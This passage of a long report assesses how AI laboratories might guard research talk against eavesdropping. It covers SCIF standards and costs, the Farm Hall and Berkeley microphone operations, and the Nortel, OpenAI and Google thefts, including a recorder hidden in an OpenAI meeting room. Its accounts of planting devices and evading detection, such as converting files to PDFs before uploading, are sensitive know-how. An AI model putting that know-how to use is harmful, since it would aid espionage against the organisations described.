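| Bug sweep | No general requirement | Mandatory for new rooms and major renovations |
| Personal devices | Possible after a risk assessment | Prohibited |

The acoustic requirement is the same in both columns. An embassy-grade room differs mainly in who builds it, what materials they use and how closely someone checks their work. The technicians who watch uncleared workers hold top-secret clearances and have training in surveillance and construction, unlike the Marine guards in Moscow. In the more dangerous locations, they start watching when work begins on adjoining areas, even before work on the secure room.

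The rules on materials address the problem of concrete parts cast in Soviet factories. Materials that inspectors cannot check must normally come from American suppliers, and they travel under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If an escort loses sight of a shipment, builders may not use it in the SCIF. When cleared staff have to buy such materials locally, they choose among several suppliers at random, give no warning and do not reveal the purpose. They avoid returning to the same shop, since a foreign intelligence service could notice the pattern and tamper with the next delivery.

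Converting ordinary office space takes more than soundproofing. If an agency extends an overseas SCIF into an area it has not kept secure, workers must strip out as much of the existing interior as possible, and the area must then be swept for hidden devices. New plasterboard over an old wall would leave any device inside the wall in place.

The overseas rules would not apply to a laboratory in San Francisco, but its surroundings could still justify following some of them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells planners to identify the other occupants of shared and neighbouring buildings, and says that rooms in the United States may need extra protection in areas where countries with strong technical spying capabilities have diplomatic missions. A company can check who its neighbours are, but it can consult the classified threat list only if the government gives it access.

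### Who can get a room accredited

A private company can have an accredited SCIF if it has a government sponsor. According to Fisher, private businesses have more than ten thousand secure areas, though this figure includes types of room other than SCIFs. Under ODNI's directive, only the head of an intelligence agency or their delegate can accredit a SCIF, and the directive covers only rooms where people handle SCI. According to the Department of Defense, even top-secret information does not require a SCIF unless it is also SCI.

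In the Defense Department, an accrediting official must first sponsor any SCIF project. Someone must also certify that the work has a clear operational need for the room and that no existing SCIF can meet it. A laboratory with no classified work cannot satisfy this test, however valuable its research, so it could build a room to the specification but not get it accredited.

A laboratory with a classified contract might get a government sponsor for a secure room, but the room could suit its commercial research poorly. Every researcher without clearance would need a cleared escort, and the government would have to approve any laptop that could record or transmit. A company could instead build its own room with the same walls, device rules and visitor controls but without the clearance system, as later proposals for AI companies aim to do.

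The specification allows a simpler kind of room, called a temporary secure working area, which hosts secret work for fewer than 40 hours a month and can be approved for up to a year at a time. It needs no special construction except to meet the acoustic standard for discussions, but it must have an approved lock and may not store SCI. Only people approved for SCI may enter during secret meetings, and only people with at least a secret clearance may enter at other times. A laboratory could similarly restrict access to one meeting room at all times and admit only the relevant team during sensitive discussions.

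A company that builds without a sponsor has no accrediting official to check the result. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to build to SCIF standards, including claims about prefabricated rooms, "may not be accurate". An independent acoustic test of the finished room would at least show whether speech can be heard outside it.

### Cost and waiting time

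*Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a 2025 article in the trade magazine Area Development, puts average construction costs at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those rates, a 600-square-foot meeting room would cost $210,000 to $600,000. Fisher says a compliant area costs several times as much as ordinary office space.

Small SCIFs cost more per square foot because each one needs a design, an alarm, an access control system and a sound-rated door. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price of building* notes that cutting a room from 600 to 300 square feet does not halve its price. The company sells these rooms, but its reasoning is valid.

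These figures do not cover embassy-grade construction. The Department of Defense (2013) warned in an earlier edition of its building criteria that SCIFs abroad could cost significantly more, mainly because of rules on who may design and build them and who may enter the site. A laboratory that wanted cleared builders and guarded materials would face similar extra costs, even in California.

A single room still costs far less than the $100 million at which Dario Amodei valued some algorithmic secrets, but the wait may matter more than the price. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's guide for landlords and tenants, gives 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. An unaccredited company room doesn't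 need government approval, but specialised doors and shielding materials can still arrive late.

The standard may also change during construction. According to Fisher, a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. In October 2025, Stolley and colleagues told landlords to expect that radio shielding would become compulsory and that many existing rooms would have to be completely rebuilt. On 4 May 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, which contractors had used to prepare for the 2028 date. Cushman & Wakefield reports that version 1.5.1 remains in force, but that a revision is coming and will not exempt rooms that are already accredited. A laboratory that builds now could install the radio-shielding foil while the walls are open, since adding it later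 would mean taking them apart.

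## What eavesdroppers learned from physicists: Farm Hall and Berkeley

The targets in Moscow and Dili were diplomats and ministers, whose secrets were mostly opinions and instructions. Technical secrets are harder to follow by ear because they often depend on numbers, equations and drawings. Two microphone operations recorded nuclear physicists in the 1940s, and enough has since become public to judge how much the listeners learned.

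### Listening at Farm Hall

In May and June 1945 an Allied mission called Alsos captured ten German scientists, nine of whom had worked on Germany's nuclear project. They included Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission. British intelligence held them from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where it had installed microphones before they arrived. The British had already bugged captured officers, having found that prisoners often revealed more to one another than to an interrogator.

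Major T. H. Rittner led a team of about eight that recorded the scientists on shellac-coated discs. The team transcribed and translated only what they thought relevant, about a tenth of the words they heard, then resurfaced and reused the discs. *Bomb Apologetics* describes how Rittner condensed the English text into weekly or fortnightly reports. The first copy went to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. The 24 reports cover six months of talk by ten people in a little over 250 pages.

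The written record of Farm Hall leaves out a good deal. A transcript flattens tone of voice, as Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) points out, and only the English translation survives, apart from a few passages. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, an abridged text of the report for 6 and 7 August, has question marks after several surnames. At one point in a discussion of how the Americans had separated uranium, the transcriber noted only that everyone was talking at once.

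The listeners also had to know what to listen for. A former listener recalls in The JC's *They bugged the Nazis* that the instructions at two sister sites for captured officers were to note anything about the German army, such as its organisation. Instructions like these work for military information, but only a specialist would recognise a new idea in physics. Software can now transcribe and translate speech, but someone must still identify the important parts.

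Rittner prompted the scientists' discussion on 6 August by telling Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Hahn announced the news at dinner, and after the nine o'clock bulletin the British left the group alone, expecting them to talk it over. A foreign intelligence service listening to an AI laboratory could expect a similar conversation after a rival released a new model, as researchers discussed how the rival had built it, though the service could not prompt that conversation itself.

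### Heisenberg's two estimates

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps the reaction going, and anyone planning a bomb has to know roughly what it is.

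At dinner Heisenberg doubted that the bomb was nuclear at all. Hahn asked why he had once spoken of 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and now spoke of two tons, and Heisenberg would not commit himself. Later that evening, when the bulletin had removed any doubt, he explained his reasoning to Hahn in private. If each neutron produces two more, it takes about 80 doublings to reach the 10²⁴ or so neutrons needed for a large explosion. He assumed that a neutron travels about six centimetres between collisions, each time in a random direction. The typical distance covered then grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gave him the radius of the lump:

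$$R = 6\ \text{cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54\ \text{cm}$$

He put the weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy correct this to 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His method was also wrong, because it assumed the lump had to be wide enough for 80 steps in a row. It only has to be wide enough for the neutrons to cause new fissions faster than they escape.

On 14 August, eight days later, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper calculation. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) gives his new radius as 6.2 centimetres. A sphere of that radius would contain about 660 times less uranium than one with a radius of 54 centimetres. According to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), he had independently reproduced the calculation taught in 1943 at Los Alamos, the American bomb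 laboratory, as closely as his data allowed.

A spy who heard only the first conversation would have learned the right principle but a badly wrong number. Heisenberg had correctly told Hahn that a bomb needs fast neutrons and pure uranium-235, and an intelligence service with its own physicists could have redone the calculation. Britain's bomb research started from a similar mixture. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum that gave a critical radius of only 2.1 centimetres. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) says that the memorandum seriously underestimated the critical mass, but that its essential physics was correct and it gave the government something to act on.

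Heisenberg's quick recovery suggests how much a researcher can gain just from knowing that something works. He had apparently made no bomb calculation during the war, but once he knew that a bomb existed, he needed only eight days to work one out. He built on his own reactor theory of 1939, so a less prepared listener would have taken longer. A listener would also have had gaps to fill, because Heisenberg's lecture used a short-cut formula that he didn't explain and that Meyer and Schwarz were still trying to account for seventy years later.

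### Mistake or deception?

Some historians doubt that the first estimate was an honest mistake. Meyer and Schwarz argue that Heisenberg had long known the critical mass was in the range of kilograms. A German report of 1942 put it between 10 and 100 kilograms, and they attribute that estimate to him. In their view, he spoke of tons at dinner in case the British were listening, because he hoped to trade his knowledge for concessions. They think he used the crude calculation later that evening only because Hahn was a chemist and needed a simple explanation.

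Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that Heisenberg understood more and hid it from Hahn. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the two explanations together proved that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb. As *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* recounts, Bethe reasoned that Heisenberg lacked critical information on 6 August but could derive it as soon as he tried.

The scientists had thought of microphones. On 6 July Kurt Diebner, a former army research official, wondered aloud whether the house had any. Heisenberg laughed and said the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods". His wife later wrote that some of the group had searched behind pictures and under the carpet, and that he had meant his remark as a joke on anyone listening. Sir Charles Frank, who edited the transcripts, concluded that the Germans had not tried to feed the Allies information.

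The conversations recorded on 6 August support Frank. Walther Gerlach, the project's administrator, warned Hahn that they could discuss some things among themselves but not in front of "these two Englishmen", and the microphones picked up the warning. He was careful around outsiders he could see but relaxed among colleagues, as most researchers probably are. The deception theory also has to explain why Heisenberg gave the right answer in the same house eight days later, though by then he may have felt he had nothing left to protect.

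Wartime documents give a fuller picture of what Heisenberg knew than his conversation with Hahn does. *A lecture on bomb physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a February 1942 talk in which he showed senior officials that he understood the basic ways of obtaining material for a bomb. An intelligence service that judged him only by what he said on the night of Hiroshima would have underrated him.

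### What the Allies learned about the German project

The scientists kept contradicting one another about the physics, so the recordings were a better guide to the state of the project. They agreed that they had concentrated on a reactor, which they called an engine. Karl Wirtz said only one man had worked on a separation method to which the Americans might have assigned ten thousand. Erich Bagge complained that the project had treated uranium separation as a side issue, and said he had built his own apparatus against Heisenberg's wishes.

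Some of the talk was quite specific. Paul Harteck recalled three ways of producing heavy water, a material for the reactor, at costs from about 50 pfennigs to 2 marks a gram, and that one process would have needed 50 workers to make two tons a year. People often remember costs, staff numbers and the names of methods, and a rival who overheard them would learn how large an effort is and where it is stuck.

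The British also learned about the physicists' roles and resentments. Wirtz said that Gerlach and Diebner had worked against the others and tried to take the reactor from them. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker thought that only Wirtz and Harteck had worked seriously on uranium. Diebner predicted that some of his colleagues would try to sell themselves to the British major. An intelligence service looking for a recruit could have used these remarks to identify candidates and their grievances.

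The scientists themselves treated names as evidence. Weizsäcker remembered a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric in America. He did not think much of the man, but took his employment as a sign that the Americans were pursuing the work.

Some of their guesses about the American bomb were right and some were wrong. Harteck suggested huge numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight, and Wirtz suggested diffusion. Popp and colleagues describe how the Americans had used both methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Earlier that evening Heisenberg had suggested that it was all a bluff, and Hahn was ready to bet on it. Groves could tell which guesses were right because he already knew the answer, but a spy trying to learn it would have heard all three in the same confident tone.

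The scientists also disagreed about why they had failed. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed, but Hahn did not believe him. Bagge called the claim absurd, at least for the group as a whole. Harteck blamed a lack of staff and money. Historians have since used the transcripts to present Heisenberg both as a man who denied Hitler the bomb and as a willing servant of the regime. A company that overheard a rival abandoning a method would have similar trouble working out why, since the cause might be a failed experiment, a tight budget or a quarrel.

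The microphones recorded the scientists before they had settled on a public account. On 8 August they agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. According to Physics Today, the memorandum differed in some respects from the recorded conversations, in which several scientists had argued that Germany could have succeeded with an earlier start or more support.

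Even so, the recordings mostly confirmed what the Allies already believed. By November 1944 Alsos had gathered enough evidence to convince its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was not building a bomb. The mission also collected some 400 secret German reports, and the historian Mark Walker later based the first thorough account of the project on them.

Farm Hall was close to ideal for eavesdropping. The British chose the house, and the scientists could not leave and had little to do but talk. But they were not running experiments there, and microphones in a working laboratory would also have picked up the settings, test results and plans that a team discusses every day.

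### The visitor at Steve Nelson's house

In the Berkeley case, the FBI overheard someone who seemed to be giving secrets away. Steve Nelson became chairman of the Communist Party's San Francisco branch in 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Steve Nelson*, he befriended left-leaning physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, where the Radiation Laboratory was working on the bomb. In March 1943, an FBI microphone in his home recorded a late-night visitor telling him about the process of making an atomic bomb.

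Spartacus Educational's *Joseph Weinberg*, a brief secondary account, adds that the visitor wanted to copy a formula written in another scientist's handwriting. Soon afterwards, Nelson secretly met a Soviet contact in a park. If the account is right, even two people in the same room needed the paper because talking was not enough. The FBI could learn from its microphone that the formula existed, but could get the formula only if someone read it aloud.

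Investigators identified the visitor as Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist at the Radiation Laboratory. A congressional committee called him "Scientist X" and accused him of spying. In 1949 he denied ever meeting Nelson. Prosecutors charged him with perjury in 1952, and he was acquitted less than a year later, according to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him, which also describes the FBI's recording as illegal.

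The government never tried Weinberg for espionage, apparently because its only evidence came from the surveillance of Nelson's home, according to an FBI file quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*. The museum treats the identification as established, and the FBI was in a good position to make it, but no court ever confirmed it. A foreign service would not need evidence that a court would accept, and it would care less about the speaker's name than about whether he knew the subject.

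The conversation also took place in a private house, so a soundproof room at the Radiation Laboratory would not have changed what the visitor told Nelson or what the FBI heard.

### The papers Klaus Fuchs handed over

The Soviet bomb project got its most useful designs from insiders who wrote them down. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on uranium separation in New York and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a written description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs confessed in 1950.

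Fuchs knew which results were sound and which his colleagues had abandoned. He could look up a figure before writing it down, and his handlers could send him questions. Someone listening through a microphone has to wait for the subject to come up, and may hear a figure that the speaker later corrects in another room.

Much of the knowledge at Los Alamos would also have been hard to learn by eavesdropping. The laboratory employed about 2,500 people at its peak. According to Popp and colleagues, the staff had to find an alloy that kept plutonium in shape and make a set of explosives fire almost simultaneously. Such work produces tables of measurements, drawings of parts and step-by-step procedures, which colleagues refer to when they talk but seldom read out in full.

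The comparison may understate what microphones can collect. The scientists at Farm Hall had no bomb design to give away, and no one is known to have bugged Los Alamos. A microphone in its meeting rooms might have revealed far more than the one in Nelson's house.

An AI training method is also easier to convey in speech than a bomb design, because it has no machined parts and many of its settings are single numbers. A foreign intelligence service would still need an insider or access to a computer to get the code and data, and it could learn from overheard conversations whom to approach.

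## How technology firms have lost research: Nortel, OpenAI and Google

Most of the research that technology companies are known to have lost was in writing, as were the designs Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Hackers took reports and e-mails from the telecommunications company Nortel and forum posts from OpenAI, and an engineer copied files at Google. But in October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's conference rooms.

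### Seven passwords at Nortel

Nortel Networks was a Canadian maker of telephone and internet equipment. Intruders had access to its computers from at least 2000, according to a 2012 CTV News report on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. They used the passwords of seven executives, including the chief executive, to download technical papers, research and development reports and business plans. Graham Cluley's *Nortel veteran claims Chinese hackers stole its data for nearly 10 years* reports that they also took employees' e-mails.

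Nortel discovered the intrusion in 2004, reportedly because someone noticed unusual downloads under a senior executive's name. The company changed the stolen passwords but did not get the intruders out. In 2009, the year Nortel filed for bankruptcy, its investigator Brian Shields found that company laptops contained rootkits, programs that hide deep inside an operating system. According to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012), the rootkits were sending e-mails and other sensitive material to servers near Beijing over an encrypted channel.

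Most of this account comes from Shields, who had worked at Nortel for 19 years and led a six-month inquiry into the breach. He was well placed to know, but he was also criticising a former employer that no longer existed and could not respond. He believed the intruders were based in China. The location of the servers supports that but does not identify who was using them.

Shields said Nortel's intruders had "access to everything" and only had to decide what they wanted. They could search, reread and come back the next week, whereas the British listeners at Farm Hall had to choose what to select as people spoke.

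Nortel could have limited the damage in two ways, but soundproof rooms would not have helped. It could have compartmentalized its research, giving each person or system only the part it needed, so that seven passwords would not have opened so much of it. In 2004 it could also have rebuilt the infected computers instead of only changing passwords, which would probably have prevented five years of losses.

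### The reported microphones at Nortel's old campus

In September 2013 the *Ottawa Citizen* reported that workers had found electronic eavesdropping devices at Nortel's former campus in Ottawa, which Canada's Department of National Defence was converting into its headquarters. The newspaper could not establish whether the devices had been planted recently or were left over from spying on Nortel, according to a copy of the article posted by ComSec LLC (2013), a company that sells bug sweeps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Was Nortel's Ottawa Campus bugged?* notes that the newspaper's unnamed sources believed the devices dated from Nortel's time.

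The department at first refused to discuss its security measures. A day after the story appeared, a spokeswoman for the defence minister, Rob Nicholson, said security officials had assured the government "that they have not discovered any bugs or listening devices". The *Citizen* then reported the denial, according to WRAL TechWire. According to *Canada's new defense HQ bugged* (2013), the broadcaster CTV said the discovery had led the military to reconsider the move.

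The evidence for the microphones is therefore a report from unnamed sources, which the government denied on the record. The denial isn't conclusive either, because the spokeswoman was passing on what officials had told her, and the government had a reason to play the problem down, with a billion dollars at stake. But nobody has publicly identified a device, the person who planted it or anything it recorded. The story remains unproven and shouldn't count as an example of a technology company losing research to a hidden microphone.

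The claim has nevertheless come to be repeated as fact. Army.ca's *Department of National Defence’s new $1-billion facility falls short on security* (2016), a forum copy of a newspaper article, states in passing that the department had cleared the campus of devices planted by corporate spies. The article's main point, which is more useful to a laboratory, is that after years of work the site still did not meet the standards of Canada's closest intelligence allies for top-secret work. The department had bought an ordinary corporate campus, and even a defence ministry found it difficult to convert to that standard.

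### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker took details of how those technologies were designed but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024).

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says they also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They did not inform law enforcement either, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The public found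 out in July 2024, when two people familiar with the incident spoke to the *New York Times*.

Of the known hacks, the one at OpenAI comes closest to eavesdropping on research talk, because the hacker took conversations between colleagues rather than models or code. Forum posts can contain the same things as a meeting, such as a method, a setting that worked or an account of a failed experiment. In some ways they are more useful to a thief than a recording. A post can include an equation or a graph, and it shows who wrote it. A thief can also search the forum for every earlier discussion of the same subject, while a microphone picks up only what is said after someone plants it.

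People may also say things aloud that they would not put in writing, particularly doubts about a project or criticism of a colleague. The physicists at Farm Hall constantly made such remarks. A hacker who reads only the forum misses them, but perhaps misses few of the technical details.

OpenAI has not said which designs the hacker read about, how long the access lasted or how the company discovered it. Outsiders don't know how the hacker got in, so they can't say what would have prevented the breach, though dividing the forum by project would have limited what someone could read with a single stolen login. It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether the company was right to be confident that the hacker was a private individual, and even someone with no government ties could sell the stolen information to a government.

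When a team discusses a method in a soundproof room and then posts a summary for absent colleagues, the room protects the method only if the team restricts access to the summary as tightly as access to the room.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He first copied text into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which the indictment says helped him avoid immediate detection.

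The files Ding took described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, including designs for the company's own chips. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. A microphone would be a poor way to collect such material, because reading that many pages aloud, at two minutes each, would take more than 460 hours, and chip designs would make little sense without the drawings.

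While copying the files, Ding was also working with two Chinese companies. One had offered to make him its chief technology officer and paid him $14,800 a month from June 2022, as WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm* reports from the indictment. He founded the other in 2023. That November he told an investor conference in Beijing that his team knew Google's computing platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government.

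Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, while Ding was in China, according to the indictment. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Less than two weeks before he resigned that month, he downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer. Google then learned of his speech in Beijing, cut off his access and searched his network history, where it found the previous year's uploads, about nineteen months after the first one. The indictment also says that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work in the United States.

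Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, and in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

On 20 August 2026, seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He upheld the seven theft convictions, each carrying up to ten years in prison. In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal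 After IP Theft Trial*. Chhabria was due to sentence Ding on 1 September. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his company, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes. The sanctions also covered a Chinese start-up investor, MiraclePlus, and three of its affiliates.

Google could have stopped much of this with ordinary controls, such as blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts or looking more closely when an engineer copied large amounts of text from confidential files. A check on outside employment might have found the monthly salary. Instead, Ding's sales pitch helped expose him. An employee who copied a few pages and never mentioned them to investors would have been much harder to catch.

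### What departing staff carry

Companies also accuse one another of stealing secrets through the people they hire. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued one of its first engineers, who had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had taken secrets about its Grok model and had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

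In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over secrets about consumer hardware, as Gurman (2026) describes in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*. Apple alleges that OpenAI's recruiters asked candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring prototypes to interviews. One candidate allegedly replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". *Apple accuses OpenAI of telling recruits to bring Apple prototypes to interviews* (Fox Business) quotes this reply and reports Apple's figure of more than 400 former employees now working at OpenAI.

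These are allegations by competitors with money at stake, and Apple's case concerns devices rather than methods of training models. The account of the interviews is still relevant to speech, because a rival can use a job interview to question someone who knows the work and ask for clarification. The conversation takes place in the rival's office, where the candidate's employer can't protect it.

Much of this movement is legal. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs may not take confidential files or disclose specific secrets, but may use general skill and experience. This boundary is hard to enforce when the secret is small. Someone who has spent a year training models with a method like GRPO knows that it works, which settings made it unstable and which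 alternatives failed, and will still know this when they start work on a similar problem elsewhere.

A foreign government can also hire researchers away by backing a company that offers high salaries. But a researcher may refuse to move, the old employer will notice the departure, and the researcher's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. A hidden microphone can keep collecting new material, and the laboratory may not change its plans because it does not know about the microphone.

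### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments.

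OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and fired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. Agents arrested him on 9 October. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere had filmed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, according to the complaint, and a bag he left elsewhere in the building contained a second recorder.

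Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge doesn't require proof that he worked for a government, but prosecutors have since alleged that he did. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) reports that they argued on 19 October that he was likely to flee and should stay in custody. They said he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country that month, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

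In November prosecutors added that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI had said in October that it saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements can be true, since plenty of confidential research falls outside those categories. Later in November Alfozan left custody on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

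Alfozan has not been convicted of anything. There is strong evidence that somebody hid a recorder, since OpenAI confirmed the find and the government published a photograph of the device, but the evidence that Saudi Arabia was behind it is weaker. That evidence comes from prosecutors arguing for detention, and a family's plane tickets do not show who asked for a recording. In the Ding case, the jury accepted the allegation that the theft was for a foreign government, but the judge did not. Even if Saudi Arabia was involved, it is not publicly known whether anyone retrieved a recording or learned anything from it.

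The method was far simpler than anything in Moscow. It required no listening post, builders or hole in the wall, because the alleged culprit already had a badge for the building. This fits the view of the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that attackers at every tier can readily exploit people. An employee is an even easier way in than the contractors, visitors and deliveries that earlier bugging operations suggested were the most likely routes.

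Some parts of the American standard would have helped OpenAI. A lock that admitted only people on an approved list could have kept an unauthorised engineer out, and regular equipment inspections would have found anything plugged into the television. A radio search alone might have missed the recorder, since a device that only stores speech emits no signal to detect. Thicker walls would not have helped, because the recorder was inside the room, and neither would the most expensive parts of an embassy-grade project, such as cleared builders and guarded materials.

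The lock would not stop someone invited to the meeting from carrying a recorder in a pocket. Preventing that requires banning devices and enforcing the ban at the door, which researchers would notice every day.

The recorder also had a weakness that a transmitter does not, because someone had to come back to collect it. The FBI's most damaging footage allegedly shows Alfozan doing so.

### How much the public record leaves out

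One public case says very little about how many laboratories someone has bugged. A bug enters the public record only if somebody finds it and then somebody talks about it. Suppose that half of all hidden devices are eventually found and that companies or prosecutors reveal one find in five. Then each device has a one in ten chance of becoming public. If spies had planted *n* devices, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

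$$(1 - 0.1)^n$$

For five devices that is 59 percent, and for twenty it is still 12 percent. These rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but similar figures would lead to the same conclusion. The lack of known cases before October 2026 was only weak evidence of safety, and a single known case now is consistent with one operation or a dozen.

Staff found the OpenAI recorder on 30 September, but the complaint did not become public until 13 October, so a search for bugged AI laboratories before then would have missed the case. It became public because there was a suspect to arrest. If OpenAI had found the device but not the person responsible, it might have had good reasons to keep quiet, such as to avoid warning the culprit.

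Companies have kept quiet about other losses for much longer. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach about fifteen months after the staff did, and of the Nortel intrusion eight years after the company discovered it. Nortel did not disclose the intrusion to potential buyers of its businesses, according to CTV News. American breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, and listed companies must also report cyber incidents that matter to investors. The loss of a training method through a microphone may fall outside both rules.

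The known cases are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Ding advertised what he had taken, and the person who hid the recorder at OpenAI returned to the room after a camera had been installed. A well-run intelligence service would avoid both mistakes, and a laboratory cannot count on a defector to reveal the spying, as one did with the Moscow microphones.

In 2024 Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, said that a security official at a leading laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own work (The Washington Times, 2024). The newspaper's account is third-hand, but the reasoning would be poor whoever used it, since a thief can use a stolen method in secret.

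Harris's claim that American AI research was being stolen "on a routine basis" goes too far in the other direction. He cited no documented theft to support it, and the weakness of the public record doesn't prove that thefts are common. His firm's investigators had more concrete evidence of carelessness. They heard of researchers taking their laptops to work at a nearby Starbucks, where people could overhear them without a hidden microphone.

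The record is probably less complete for hidden microphones than for stolen files, because speech leaves no log. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads months later from its network history, and Nortel's investigator could trace where its documents had gone. If someone removes a recorder before anyone finds it, the company cannot later find out that it was there or which meetings it captured.

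## What AI laboratories already do about overheard research

Speech leaves no log, so a laboratory has to find a hidden microphone while it is still in place or keep valuable conversations away from it. Anthropic has published a plan to search its offices, and OpenAI has reportedly restricted who may discuss some projects and where. These two companies may not be typical of the industry.

### Anthropic's plan to sweep its offices

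In October 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable. On an accompanying web page, it described the security measures it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. It planned to "conduct regular Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM) at physical spaces", meaning sweeps for hidden devices, using "advanced detection equipment" and adapting the sweeps to particular events, threats or incidents. It also planned to search its premises for intruders and have testers try to defeat its physical security.

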